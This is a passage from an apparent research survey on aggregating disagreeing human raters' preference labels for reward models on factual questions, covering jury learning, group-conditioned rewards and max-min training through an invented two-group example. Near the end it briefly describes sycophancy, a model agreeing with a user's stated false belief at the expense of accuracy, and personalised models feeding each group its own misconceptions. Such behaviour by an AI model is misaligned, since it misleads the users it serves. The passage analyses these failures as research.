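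Risk aversion worked on jailbreaks because raters tended to disagree about the harmful answers, which were also helpful, and the designers wanted the objection about harm to prevail. *RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) applies a similar idea to answers that have to meet several criteria. It penalises answers that do well on some criteria and badly on others, and it raised the score on a medical benchmark from 0.207 to 0.254. Failing a medical criterion is a reason to reject an answer, but a rater's objection to a factual answer is a good reason only if the rater is right. Many raters may object to a true answer that contradicts a popular belief.

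### Using the spread to decide what to check

Wang and colleagues tested two uses of the predicted spread on the PPE Correctness tasks, in which the reward model must pick a correct answer from several candidates. In one, the model had to choose every time, and subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each candidate's mean score raised average accuracy from 57.6% to 57.8% with 32 candidates.

The spread was more useful for deciding when not to choose a candidate. The researchers estimated the probability that the second-placed candidate was really better than the first, then set aside the 30% of items with the highest probabilities. On the remaining items, accuracy rose from 50.8% to 57.0% in mathematics, from 44.7% to 48.3% on graduate-level science questions and from 60.9% to 62.9% on a broad set of exam questions. Some of this gain may come from the means alone, because the estimated probability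 is also high when two candidates have similar means.

For factual preference labels, a developer could send the most contested pairs to a fact-checker before training. Both pairs in the two-question example split 55 to 45, so both would be sent. At the earlier estimate of about $7.50 to verify a claim from scratch, checking one claim per pair would cost about $15. The checks would correct the label on question 1 and confirm the label on question 2.

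General-purpose preference data would produce many unnecessary checks, since most of its disagreements concern style, length or unclear prompts. A developer could reduce the number of checks by asking raters to score correctness separately, as HelpSteer2 does, and flagging only disagreements about correctness.

Checking only the pairs with a high predicted spread would still miss the most widespread misconceptions. If 95 of 100 raters choose the false answer, the spread is small and the pair looks settled. To find such errors, a developer would also have to check a random sample of the pairs on which raters agreed.

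## Modelling individual raters and choosing a jury

If a dataset records which rater cast each vote, a developer can train a model to predict how each rater would judge a new item, then choose whose predicted votes should count. This could give more weight to a correct minority if the developer chooses the right raters.

### One output for each rater

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, built models of this kind for hate speech. They used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labelled by about three of 18 raters. In their most successful design, a language model, the encoder, turns each post into a list of numbers, and a separate output layer for each rater uses those numbers to predict that rater's label. Training on one rater's label adjusts both that rater's layer and the shared encoder, so it can also improve the predictions for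 the other raters. The model predicts all 18 raters' labels for a post, then takes a majority vote.

The researchers scored each model on how well it predicted the majority label, using F1, which penalises both missed hate speech and false alarms. The shared model scored 59.5 out of 100, compared with 57.3 for an ordinary model trained on majority labels. The 18 separate models took seven times as long to train as the shared one and scored only 53.5, probably because some raters had labelled too few posts.

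The shared design also performed worse when raters had supplied little data. On a set of Reddit posts labelled for six emotions by 82 raters, it beat the ordinary model on two emotions. When the researchers kept only the 53 raters with more than 1,000 labels each, it beat the ordinary model on four, though the ranges of scores still overlapped. Few people who label preference data judge more than 1,000 pairs.

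On a factual question, predicting raters' votes and then taking the majority works like enlarging the panel, which amplifies whichever tendency the raters already have. If 55% of a large pool of raters would choose the true answer, a majority of three randomly chosen raters would be right 57% of the time, while the majority of correctly predicted votes from the whole pool would be right every time. If only 45% would choose the true answer, the predicted majority would always be wrong.

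These models don't estimate the truth. *Beyond Consensus* writes the prediction as p(y | h, e), the probability of a label y given numerical descriptions of the item (h) and the rater (e), with no term for the correct answer. The usual tests don't measure correctness either. In one of the two tasks in the competition *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), entrants had to predict the label that a particular rater would give, so a model that correctly predicts a rater's vote for "Jacob Zuma" would get full marks.

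### Predicting the views of the group a text targets

Once a model can predict individual votes, someone has to decide which votes matter. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, automated this choice for offensive text. One part of their system predicts which group a comment might harm. Another takes a written description of a rater and the comment, and predicts how offensive that rater would find it on a scale from 0 to 4. For a comment about women, the system would report the predicted ratings of the female raters.

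Descriptions of the raters reduced the average error in predicting individual ratings from 0.88 to 0.69. The error in predicting the average rating given by members of the targeted group fell from 0.76 to 0.59. Identifying the group was harder. On 100 comments the researchers checked by hand, the system named exactly the right groups 58% of the time and was at least partly right 81% of the time.

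Survey answers about raters' experiences and opinions of online content reduced the individual error to 0.79, as did demographic details alone. Combining the two reduced it to 0.69.

Fleisig and colleagues favour listening to the targeted group because its members would suffer the harm and probably have relevant experience. Only their experience is a reason to trust them on a factual question. In the earlier dialect case, a similar system might choose speakers of African American English, and they would be right about the witness's sentence. In the election case, where no group has special knowledge, a system that looked for the people most affected by the answer might choose the losing candidate's supporters.

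### How jury learning works

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer choose a jury of modelled raters and combines their predicted votes into one verdict. The default jury has 12 seats, which the developer can assign to particular people or to any group recorded in the dataset, for example six seats to women and six to men.

To predict a juror's judgment, the system combines three embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model learns during training:

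- The content embedding represents the meaning of the comment. It comes from a language model trained on tweets.
- The group embeddings represent what raters of the same gender, race, political affiliation and so on have in common. The system learns them from everyone in the group, which helps when each person has supplied few labels.
- The rater embedding represents how one person differs from the groups they belong to.

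A neural network designed for recommender systems turns these into a predicted score, much as a streaming service predicts how a subscriber would rate a film. A streaming service usually has other people's ratings of the same film, but nobody has rated the new comment, so the system has to rely on the comment's resemblance to ones the raters have already seen.

The system then draws 12 raters at random to fill the specified seats, predicts their scores and takes the mean. In the experiments, it repeated this with 100 juries and reported the median of their means. If the task requires a yes-or-no answer, each jury decides by majority vote instead. The share of juries that reach the same verdict indicates how much the result depends on who was drawn.

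Gordon and colleagues say that this median-of-means method works well when predictions are wrong for a few jurors but less well when they are wrong for most. If most jurors share a false belief, the median will be false even if the system predicts every vote correctly.

A developer can also vary the jury's makeup by item. In one example, six of the 12 seats stay fixed, and the other six go to women when a tweet mentions #MeToo or to Black raters when it mentions #BLM.

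Finally, the system can search for a counterfactual jury, the jury closest in composition to the original that would reverse the verdict. Let p_k be the number of seats for group k and s_k the group's predicted score. A 12-person jury's score is Σ p_k·s_k / 12. The system looks for the allocation q_k that minimizes Σ (p_k − q_k)² among those whose scores cross the decision threshold. If moving one or two seats is enough, the verdict depends heavily on a choice that the developer might have made differently.

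### Results on toxicity ratings

Gordon and colleagues tested the method on 107,620 social media comments. Five people rated each comment's toxicity from 0 to 4, and there were 17,280 raters in total. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein later used the same dataset.

| Information about the raters | Average error for one rater | Average error for a ten-person jury |
|---|---|---|
| None (aggregate model) | 0.90 | 0.41 |
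| Groups only | 0.81 | not reported |
| Groups and individual identity | 0.61 | 0.27 |

Adding a rater's groups to the model reduced the error by 0.09, and adding the individual's identity reduced it by a further 0.20. People in the same group therefore differed in ways the group labels did not capture. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) points out that the study did not test a model with raters' identities but no group labels. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the group labels still helped once the model included the rater's identity.

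The researchers tested jury predictions on 550 comments that ten people had rated, comparing the average of the ten predicted ratings with the average of the real ones. The aggregate model was at a disadvantage because it predicts the same score whoever is on the panel. A later system, described in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), matched or beat jury learning on every dataset tested and took about half as long to train.

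Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries by gender, race and political affiliation, and could analyse 16 of the juries. Non-White jurors' share of the seats was 2.9 times their share of the dataset's raters. On average, the juries reversed 13.6% of the ordinary classifier's decisions about whether a comment was toxic. Raters had disagreed more about these comments than about those whose classification stayed the same.

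Some of these reversals may come from the prediction model rather than the choice of jurors, because the comparison changed both. The study also could not show that the new verdicts were more accurate, because it had no independent answer to compare them with. Seven moderators mentioned relevant experience or knowledge as a reason for giving some groups more seats, and six mentioned marginalisation or past harm. Both are plausible reasons when the question is what counts as toxic, but past harm to a group does not make its members better informed about an unrelated fact.

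### What transfers from toxicity to facts

The procedure would be easy to adapt to preference labels. A developer could replace the toxicity score with a choice between two answers, record who made each choice, and select jurors by any recorded characteristic, including profession or a test score. Gordon and colleagues suggest medicine as a future application, but they tested the procedure only on toxicity.

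Individual votes may be harder to predict on facts than on offensive language. Some people are stricter than others about offensive language, and a rater who is strict about one comment is likely to be strict about the next. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding or subtracting a constant for each rater made a toxicity model's predictions far more accurate. Factual pairs have no obvious equivalent of strictness. A rater who can name the president of South Africa may not know whether two medicines are safe together. Past votes should be most useful for predicting a rater's votes on closely related questions, or where several false beliefs come from the same source.

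*BeliefSim* (Borah, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could predict if a particular American would believe a claim. In one dataset, 409 people judged the same 100 claims. In the other, 318 people each judged three claims drawn from rumours about news events and natural disasters.

Giving the models only a person's demographic details made their predictions worse on both datasets. Adding typical survey answers from people in the same demographic group raised accuracy from 88.9% to 90.9% on the larger dataset and from 56.8% to 65.6% on the smaller one. These figures are for the category of survey question that worked best, so they may somewhat overstate the benefit.

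Borah and colleagues conclude that what people believe may be more predictive than who they are, but the survey answers were group averages, which add no information about the individual beyond their group. The models did worse when given two of the person's own judgments of other claims instead of the group averages. Two judgments are very little evidence, whereas each rater in the jury-learning dataset had labelled at least 20 comments. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that individual modelling will help as much with facts as it did with toxicity.

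Gordon and colleagues describe jury learning as a form of procedural justice, meaning that they defend how a verdict is reached and do not promise a fair outcome. Like Coyne's authority role, that defence can justify a decision about what a community will tolerate but not a verdict on a fact. A developer therefore needs another way to check whether a jury tends to be right about facts.

### Language models as predictors of disagreement

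Many datasets do not identify their raters, and collecting repeated votes is expensive. A developer might therefore ask a language model to estimate how people would vote. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested this in 60 set-ups that varied the model's size, the prompt and the type of training. They used human labels for hate speech, emotions and the chatbot preferences in HelpSteer2.

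Researchers compared chat models trained with RLHF with reasoning models trained on problems that have checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. On items where at least a third of the raters opposed the majority, the reasoning models predicted the vote share more accurately than the chat models in only 18% of comparisons. On randomly chosen items, the results were mixed. Longer reasoning rarely improved the reasoning models' predictions. However, asking the chat models to reason before answering improved their estimates on contested items in 70% of comparisons, so step-by-step reasoning was not itself the problem.

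To find out why, the researchers read 40 cases from the hate speech and emotion data in which a reasoning model and a chat model disagreed. In 85% of them, the reasoning model focused on the labelling instructions and treated everyone as applying them the same way, while the chat model took account of people's different backgrounds. The researchers suggest that training on problems with one correct answer encourages this. A similar tendency could be a serious weakness on factual questions, where a model that works out the right answer may wrongly predict that most raters would too.

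None of the methods predicted disagreement well on HelpSteer2. On its contested pairs, chat models that reasoned step by step without worked examples missed the true vote share by 20 percentage points on average. Since the minority share on these pairs was always between a third and a half, guessing 50% every time would have missed by at most 17 points.

Two small models trained on thousands of human labels were off by only 9 and 11 points, but on randomly chosen pairs, the disagreement they predicted had almost no correlation with the real amount (0.003 and 0.020). They may have predicted a close vote on most pairs. The step-by-step chat models did better, with an average correlation of 0.18, but this is too low to identify disputed pairs reliably. The reasoning models were DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models derived from it, which date from early 2025, so newer models may do better.

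Giving a language model detailed information about a person does not necessarily let it predict their answers well. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions, then had it predict that person's responses in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between predicted and real responses was 0.20, compared with 0.145 when the model was given only demographic details. The studies covered subjects such as politics, privacy and creativity, so the figures may not apply to factual preference labels.

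Peng and colleagues also found that the simulated people tended to be more rational than the real ones. On a factual question, an overly rational juror might choose the true answer where the real rater would have chosen the false one. This would improve the verdict, but only because the language model had already learned the true answer. If the model had learned the rater's misconception instead, its simulated jurors would probably choose the false answer too.

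### Twelve seats in the two-question example

Suppose a developer can predict all 100 raters' votes perfectly and gives groups A and B six jury seats each. Like the evenly split panel described earlier, this jury corrects the error on question 1 but introduces one on question 2. The expected number of votes for the true answer is 6 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.8 = 6.6 out of 12 (55%) on question 1 and 5.4 (45%) on question 2.

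| Seats for group A | Seats for group B | True answer's share, question 1 | True answer's share, question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 30% | 70% |
| 8 | 4 | 47% | 53% |
| 7 | 5 | 51% | 49% |
| 6 | 6 | 55% | 45% |
| 0 | 12 | 80% | 20% |

If group A has a seats, the true answer's expected share of the votes is 0.8 − a/24 on question 1 and 0.2 + a/24 on question 2. These shares add up to 100%, so no fixed allocation gives the true answer an expected majority on both questions. This exact trade-off is a result of the invented numbers. If 40% of group B had known the answer to question 2 instead of 20%, an even jury would have given the true answer an expected 55% of the votes on both questions.

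The system's measure of uncertainty would not show which verdict was wrong. If it drew many six-and-six juries, about 53% would favour the true answer on question 1, 21% the false one, and 26% would tie. On question 2, the figures for the true and false answers would be swapped. A counterfactual search would show that moving two seats from group B to group A reverses the expected verdict on both questions. That is a good reason to have someone check the two pairs, but it doesn't show which jury to believe.

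A conditional jury can get both questions right. Suppose the developer keeps three seats for each group and assigns the other six according to the subject. Giving those six seats to group B on question 1 and group A on question 2 raises the true answer's share to 67.5% and 57.5%. Reversing the assignment lowers it to 42.5% and 32.5%. The developer therefore has to know which group is better informed about each subject.

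When the developer trains a reward model on the even jury's vote shares, the true answer scores 0.20 higher than the false one on question 1 and 0.20 lower on question 2. Both user groups would receive the same answers, unlike with rewards that differ by group.

### Seating raters by demonstrated knowledge

Group B does better than group A on question 1 on average, but six of its 30 members hold the misconception and 21 members of group A know the right answer. Choosing jurors by what they know would exclude those six and include those 21. Between 0 and 27 of the 100 raters were right on both questions, depending on how the correct votes overlap. If at least 12 were, a jury drawn from them would choose the true answer both times.

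To find such raters, the developer could test everyone on the same subject using questions with known answers. The test would not have to be very good. On question 1, 45 raters are right and 55 are wrong, so the true answer wins among those who pass if the raters who are right are more than 55/45, or about 1.22, times as likely to pass as those who are wrong. For example, if 70% of those who are right and 50% of those who are wrong passed, the expected vote would be 31.5 to 27.5 for the true answer. If the pass rates were 55% and 50%, the false answer would still win by 27.5 to 24.75.

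Tests of general knowledge may not separate raters this well. In Allen and colleagues' study, selecting politically knowledgeable people mainly reduced the number of raters needed. That saves money when a developer pays raters for every judgment, but it matters less with jury learning, where adding another predicted vote costs almost nothing.

*Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) also found only a small benefit. The study collected 12,883 judgments of 135 popular news stories within 72 hours of publication. According to *A Modest Ox*, the researchers' account in Tech Policy Press, the most common answer from random and politically balanced crowds matched the fact-checkers' most common verdict less than 63% of the time. Crowds with high political knowledge reached 64%, and a single professional fact-checker 72.8%. Machine learning applied to the crowd's answers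 did better, reaching 68% with either 25 ordinary people or ten knowledgeable ones, close to the professional benchmark of 69.4% for the stories in that test.

Knowledge of politics may not help much with a story that appeared yesterday. Besides the timing, the researchers say their crowds may have done worse than Allen and colleagues' because all the stories came from low-quality sources and because participants saw the full article instead of only the headline and opening sentence.

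Soprano tried giving raters different weights instead of excluding some of them. Weighting fact-checking judgments by raters' political views or by their scores on a reflective-thinking test neither significantly improved nor worsened the results. The weights ranged only from 0.5 to 1, so no rater counted more than twice as much as another. The results are therefore weak evidence about stronger weighting, and neither method weighted raters by their knowledge of the claims.

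Choosing jurors by knowledge also raises the question of who decides which raters count. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026), which proposes a way to weight people who rate notes on social media posts, argues that combining information is different from holding an election. When the purpose is to find the truth, it is standard practice to give more weight to people who have been accurate. The argument is stronger for factual preference labels than for toxicity labels, where excluding someone from the jury can mean excluding their values.

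This depends, however, on how the developer measures accuracy. If raters earn weight by agreeing with the rest of the panel, an expert who notices an error everyone else missed will lose influence. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* predicts that such an expert will gain weight once later ratings match theirs, but a preference dataset may never receive later ratings. A test with independently checked answers avoids this problem. Without one, the developer would have to estimate raters' reliability from their votes.

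## Reward models conditioned on demographic group

A jury of modelled raters can draw on several groups and still return one verdict for everyone. A group-conditioned reward model takes a demographic or identity label as an input, so it can score the same answer differently for each group. Its reward has the form r(x, y, g), where x is the prompt, y the answer and g the group. The Bradley-Terry formula then applies within each group:

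P(group g prefers answer 1) = σ(r(x, y₁, g) − r(x, y₂, g))

where σ is the logistic function. With enough votes, training sets each group's reward gap to the log odds of that group's own vote.

### Four ways to build one

The easiest method is to describe the group in the prompt, for example with a line stating the user's age and education, and have an existing model score the answer. This needs no votes from the group, but the scores depend on what the model already associates with that description.

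A developer who has each group's votes can train a separate reward model for each group, or a separate adapter (a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model) or head (the final layer, which turns the model's internal representation into a score). Small groups are a problem because each group's scores depend on its own labels. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found in *SharedRep-RLHF* that a method with separate reward models served the minority roughly as well as the majority only once the minority made up about 20% of the data.

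Their alternative is a low-rank design. Let φ(x, y) be the list of d numbers with which the model represents a prompt and answer. Group g's reward is

r(x, y, g) = φ(x, y) · B w_g

where B is a d × K matrix shared by all groups and w_g is a list of K weights for group g. Each column of B stands for a trait that people might value, such as brevity. With 4,096 numbers per answer and ten groups, separate heads would need 40,960 weights, while a design with three shared traits needs 12,318. Everyone's votes help to estimate the traits, and a small group's votes have to settle only its own three weights. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, analysed a similar design with M groups and r traits. They proved that sharing multiplies the bound on the squared estimation error by about r²/M, ignoring constants and logarithms, provided r² is much smaller than both M and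 d. With 100 groups and three traits, that is a reduction of about 90%.

The fourth method needs no demographic labels, only a record of which rater cast each vote. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) start with several reward models and assign each rater to the one that gives the rater's choices the highest probability. They then retrain each model on its assigned raters' votes and repeat. In a test with 60 simulated users from two groups, the procedure sorted everyone correctly after four rounds. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) instead gives each comparison a probability of belonging to each hidden group and lets the groups' weights vary with the prompt. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes an argument by Chidambaram and colleagues that two-way comparisons can contain too little information to separate hidden groups. This is a reason to collect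 richer feedback, such as judgments on three answers at once.

On factual questions, grouping raters by their choices can isolate a misconception more sharply than grouping them by demographics. If the procedure put the 55 raters who chose the false answer on question 1 into one cluster, their vote would be unanimous, and no finite reward gap would match it.

### Serving each group its own reward

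A developer can use group rewards to train a separate language model for each group, or one model that takes the group label as input. The rewards in the two-question example are as follows.

| True answer's reward minus false answer's | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | −0.85 | 1.39 |
| Question 2 | 0.85 | −1.39 |

Conditioning on group leads the language model to give each group the false answers that most of its members chose. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer and the weight τ on the drift penalty is 0.1, group A gets the false answer to question 1 more than 99.9% of the time, compared with 88% when the developer trained on everyone's soft labels. This includes the 21 members of group A who chose the true answer.

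If the users have the same mix of groups and beliefs as the raters, half the answers they receive under group rewards are false. That is the same share as under majority labels, where everyone receives a false answer to question 1 and a true answer to question 2. But the errors are harder to notice under group rewards, because each false answer goes to the group most likely to believe it. Only 27 of every 100 false answers reach someone who knows they are false, compared with 45 under majority labels. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* mentions "echo chambers" as a risk of personalised methods in general.

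Better training makes this worse. A poorly fitted model might make no use of the group label and give the pooled gap, which favours the true answer by 0.20. A model that fits group B's votes on question 2 perfectly scores the false answer 1.39 higher. Moving the gap only 13% of the way from the pooled value to group B's value puts the false answer first.

Developers usually test reward models by their accuracy on held-out votes. This test would also favour the group-conditioned model, which reproduces both misconceptions. In the example, that model would match 73% of the 200 votes, compared with 55% for a model trained on majority labels and exactly 50% for one that always ranked the true answer first.

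The way researchers prepare group data can strengthen the effect. Zhao and colleagues built preference pairs for 13 demographic groups from survey answers, always marking the group's most common answer as chosen. This majority labelling removes disagreement within each group. They also dropped questions where all the groups being compared had the same most common answer, since those don't distinguish the groups. That filter is sensible for opinions, but if a developer applied it to questions with one true answer, every remaining question would train at least one group's model on a false answer, because the groups' most common answers would differ and at most one could be right.

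### Combining group rewards into one policy

Group rewards can also be used to train a single policy, one language model that answers everybody. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) describes a simple version in which the developer learns a reward for each type of user, takes a weighted average and relabels the preference data with it. In the two-question example, weighting by group size gives the true answer a gap of −0.18 on question 1 and 0.18 on question 2, close to the result of pooling the votes. Equal weights give 0.27 and −0.27, which corrects question 1 but makes question 2 wrong.

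Chakraborty and colleagues object to averaging because it neglects small groups. They prove that the parameters of a single reward model must differ from group u's own by at least ε(1 − η)/4D, where η is the group's share of the data, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are and D bounds the size of the numbers that represent an answer. The fit therefore gets worse as the group gets smaller or more unusual. In their experiments with a seven-billion-parameter model and users simulated by GPT-4, a single reward model predicted the minority's choices 70% of the time when the two groups were equal in size and 42% when the other was ten times larger. But the theorem is about distance from the group's preferences, and on question 1 a reward model that matched group A's preferences would score the false answer higher.

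Their remedy, MaxMin-RLHF, borrows the egalitarian rule that a society should do as well as possible by its worst-off members. It looks for the policy π that maximises

min over g of E[r(x, y, g)] − τ · (drift from the original model)

where E is the average over prompts and over the policy's answers. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy, then updates the policy to raise that group's reward. In one set of comparisons, the resulting model's answers beat the original model's 57.5% of the time by one group's preferences and 60% by the other's. A model trained on a single reward from data with a ten-to-one imbalance scored 55% and 45%. The test used only 50 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

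For question 1, let q be the probability that the policy gives the true answer. With each group's rewards centred around zero, as before, group A's expected reward is −0.85(q − ½) and group B's is 1.39(q − ½). Group A's is negative when q is above one half, group B's is negative when q is below one half, and both are zero at one half, so the lower of the two is highest there. The same holds on question 2, so a max-min policy that can randomise gives each answer half the time. With τ at 0.1, a language model that gave the true answer 90% of the time on both questions before training would give it 50% of the time afterwards.

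As with the low-quantile rule, the result depends on where the developer sets zero. Zhong and colleagues point out that adding a constant to the rewards can change which policy is best without changing any predicted vote. For example, if the developer lowers all of group A's rewards by 1, group A looks worse off, and the max-min policy gives group A's preferred answer 95% of the time on both questions.

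Common reinforcement learning methods subtract the average reward of several answers sampled for the same prompt. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a way of setting the constant. This choice also affects the max-min policy. If the samples came from a model that gave the true answer 90% of the time, the max-min policy would also give it 90% of the time, because any change from that rate would make one group worse off.

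Another option is to compare regrets, an approach that *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes to the MinMax-DPO algorithm. A group's regret is the reward it would get from its own ideal policy minus the reward it actually gets, so any constant added to the group's rewards cancels. Zhong and colleagues also study Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the groups' rewards, which requires adding a constant to keep all the rewards positive. The table shows how often each rule would give the true answer if the developer applied it to each question separately, without a drift penalty.

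| Rule for combining the groups | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average, weighted by group size | 0% | 100% |
| Average, equal weights | 100% | 0% |
| Max-min, centred rewards | 50% | 50% |
| Max-min, false answer's reward set to zero | 0% | 0% |
| Max-min, true answer's reward set to zero | 100% | 100% |
| Smallest maximum regret | 62% | 38% |
| Nash welfare, centred rewards plus 1 | 73% | 27% |

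Only one row is right on both questions, and a developer would have to know the true answers to choose it. Under Nash welfare, adding 2 instead of 1 changes the figures to 96% and 4%. Regret removes this arbitrary constant, but it favours group B on both questions because that group's votes are more one-sided.

Chakraborty and colleagues' actual objective averages each group's reward over all prompts before comparing the groups, so a loss on one question can offset a gain on another. In the example, both groups average zero under any policy that gives the true answer equally often on both questions. Policies that are always right, always wrong or right half the time therefore tie, and the drift penalty favours whichever policy is closest to the original model. A model that started out giving the true answer 90% of the time on both questions would stay there. The tie is exact because the invented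 numbers make each group's reward gap equally large on both questions, but it illustrates how little the objective depends on whether answers are true.

### When a compromise exists

The experiments that favour max-min training use preferences that a single answer can satisfy at once. In Chakraborty and colleagues' smaller test, 80% of the simulated raters wanted film reviews to be positive and 20% wanted them short, and a review can be both. Zhong and colleagues give an abstract case in which half the population values options A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. Pooled votes produce a three-way tie, but separate rewards for each group show that B is the only option both halves value above 0.

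A factual question may also have a middle option, but there is no reason to expect it to be true. In the election case, a third answer might describe the 2020 result as disputed and name no winner. If both sides ranked it second, the egalitarian rule would choose it over the answer that names Biden.

Group rewards are more promising when the groups all value accuracy and differ only in style. Mukherjee and colleagues simulated this with school mathematics problems. Correctness made up 20% of each group's score for an answer, and the other 80% was brevity for the majority and step-by-step explanation for the minority. When the minority supplied 5% of the data, their shared design achieved an average minority score of 0.288, compared with 0.137 for MaxMin-RLHF. At 15% and 20%, MaxMin-RLHF did slightly better. These scores mostly reflect style, so they do not measure how many problems each model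 got right.

The simulation also checked correctness against known answers, which guaranteed that both groups rewarded the truth. With real raters, the shared part of the model would learn what the groups believe in common. That could help a small group whose own votes are few and noisy, but the model would learn a misconception common to all the groups as readily as a fact.

### How well demographics predict judgments

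The example so far assumes that the group label is informative. In jury learning, group labels alone reduced prediction error much less than adding each rater's identity did. Ali and colleagues also found little agreement about toxicity within groups, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44 for women, men, liberals, conservatives, White raters and Black raters. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* concludes that demographic attributes are most defensible when used to define and audit a population, and least defensible when used to infer a standard group viewpoint.

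Adding a rater's demographic profile to a prompt can make a model's predictions less accurate. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested 23 open-weight models as judges of how polite, intimate or offensive a text was. They compared each model's predicted spread of ratings with 43,402 real ratings from 971 people. Without a profile, the predictions came closest to the ratings of White and college-educated people. Adding a profile improved the predictions of 10 of the 11 base models, which had learned only to continue text. Of the 12 models further trained to follow instructions, five improved, five got worse and two did not change.

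Some effects are larger than these averages. On offensiveness, telling an instruction-trained model to judge as a Black rater lowered its similarity to Black raters' actual ratings by 0.074. Black raters found the texts more offensive than average by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the profile raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost identical to the overall average, yet the profile of a woman raised predicted offensiveness by 0.039. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the profile triggers a stereotype of the group.

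The tasks were subjective, so these effects may be larger or smaller for factual questions. Training on a group's votes copies the misconceptions its members really have. If the direction of the effects holds for facts, naming the group in the prompt could also attribute to its members misconceptions that few of them hold.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, try to avoid treating a group as uniform. A language model writes several perspectives for each demographic group, predicts an answer distribution from each, and the distributions are then averaged. Across survey questions from 131 countries, the averaged predictions were 8% to 26% closer to real opinion than those of an earlier method that used one prediction per community. The method is still meant to predict what people think, so a perfect score on a question about vaccination, the paper's opening example,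 would mean matching people's attitudes, which vary even though the medical evidence is clear.

### Predicting belief and predicting truth

Borah and colleagues compared these two targets directly in BeliefSim. They measured how often a model correctly judged whether a claim was true, and how often it correctly predicted whether a particular person would believe it. On the larger of their two datasets, Grok-4-Fast judged truth correctly 97.7% of the time but predicted people's beliefs correctly only 88.6% of the time, even with the combination of demographic and survey information that helped it most. On the smaller dataset, the figures were 66.8% and 58.6%. A small Llama model was better at predicting belief (94.1%) than judging truth (91.1%) on the larger dataset.

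The Grok result is the more convincing of the two. For most of the other models, the reported truth score is identical to the score for predicting people's beliefs without a profile, which suggests that the comparison may have reused one set of figures. Regardless of these numbers, predicting the truth differs from predicting people's beliefs, because the two targets conflict whenever someone believes a false claim. A group-conditioned reward model is trained to predict beliefs.

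On the smaller dataset, accuracy also fell from 58% on claims that people mostly agreed about to 43% on the most contested ones, where the predictions would matter most. The larger dataset showed no such steady decline. Some models relied heavily on stereotypes. The researchers selected claims that people with and without a completed high school education had believed equally often, then swapped the education level in the prompt. One Llama model changed its prediction in a third of cases, while a Mistral model never did.

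### Whose opinions reward models already favour

Leaving out the group label does not make a reward model neutral. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) examined seven open reward models using 493 questions from American opinion surveys. For each question, Elle scored every answer option with the reward model, converted the scores into a probability distribution with the Bradley-Terry exponential, and measured how far that distribution was from the answers of 60 demographic groups.

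How closely a model matched people overall depended mainly on the model, but the groups matched best were largely the same across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. The education result is nearly the opposite of Occhipinti and colleagues' finding, so neither supports a general rule about whose views language technology favours. The two studies used different kinds of model and different tasks, and Elle's questions were about opinions, with no correct answers. Adding a description of the target group to the prompt did not steer the reward models away from their existing leanings.

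These leanings could come from the text the models learned from, the raters, or both. Ali and colleagues isolated the raters' influence. Their participants rated answers to a shared pool of prompts about gender. The researchers estimated that men found the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants found them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. They then trained models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups, repeating the experiment with seven language models of up to 14 billion parameters.

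Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White raters' feedback scored 4.7 points higher on the same measure than those trained on Black raters' feedback. Training on women's ratings reduced toxicity by 3.4 points more than training on men's. On these subjective measures, at least, the choice of raters can change a model's behavior even when the developer never gives it a group label.

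## What group conditioning does to factual accuracy

In the two-question example, a reward model conditioned on group learns each group's misconception along with its knowledge. This prediction comes from the Bradley-Terry arithmetic, not from measurements of a trained model. Researchers have measured how accuracy changes under related kinds of conditioning, which use survey opinions, descriptions of users or records of past conversations.

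### Three sources of false answers

Suppose a user from group A asks question 1 and gets the false answer. The model may have learned it from group A's votes, which would make it an inherited misconception. It may instead have responded to the group's name with an answer it associates with that group, whether or not the group's members believe it. Or the user may have mentioned the false belief and the model agreed at the expense of accuracy, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

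| Cause | Source of the error | What should remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited misconception | The group's votes in the training data | Correct labels for the affected questions |
| Stereotype | The group's name or description | A meaningless code in place of the name |
| Deference | A belief or objection that the user states | A neutrally worded question |

All three can produce the same wrong answer, so an accuracy score alone doesn't show which is responsible. The cause matters to developers because correcting the training labels wouldn't fix a stereotype, and removing the group's name from the prompt might leave an inherited misconception in place.

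### Stereotypes triggered by a label

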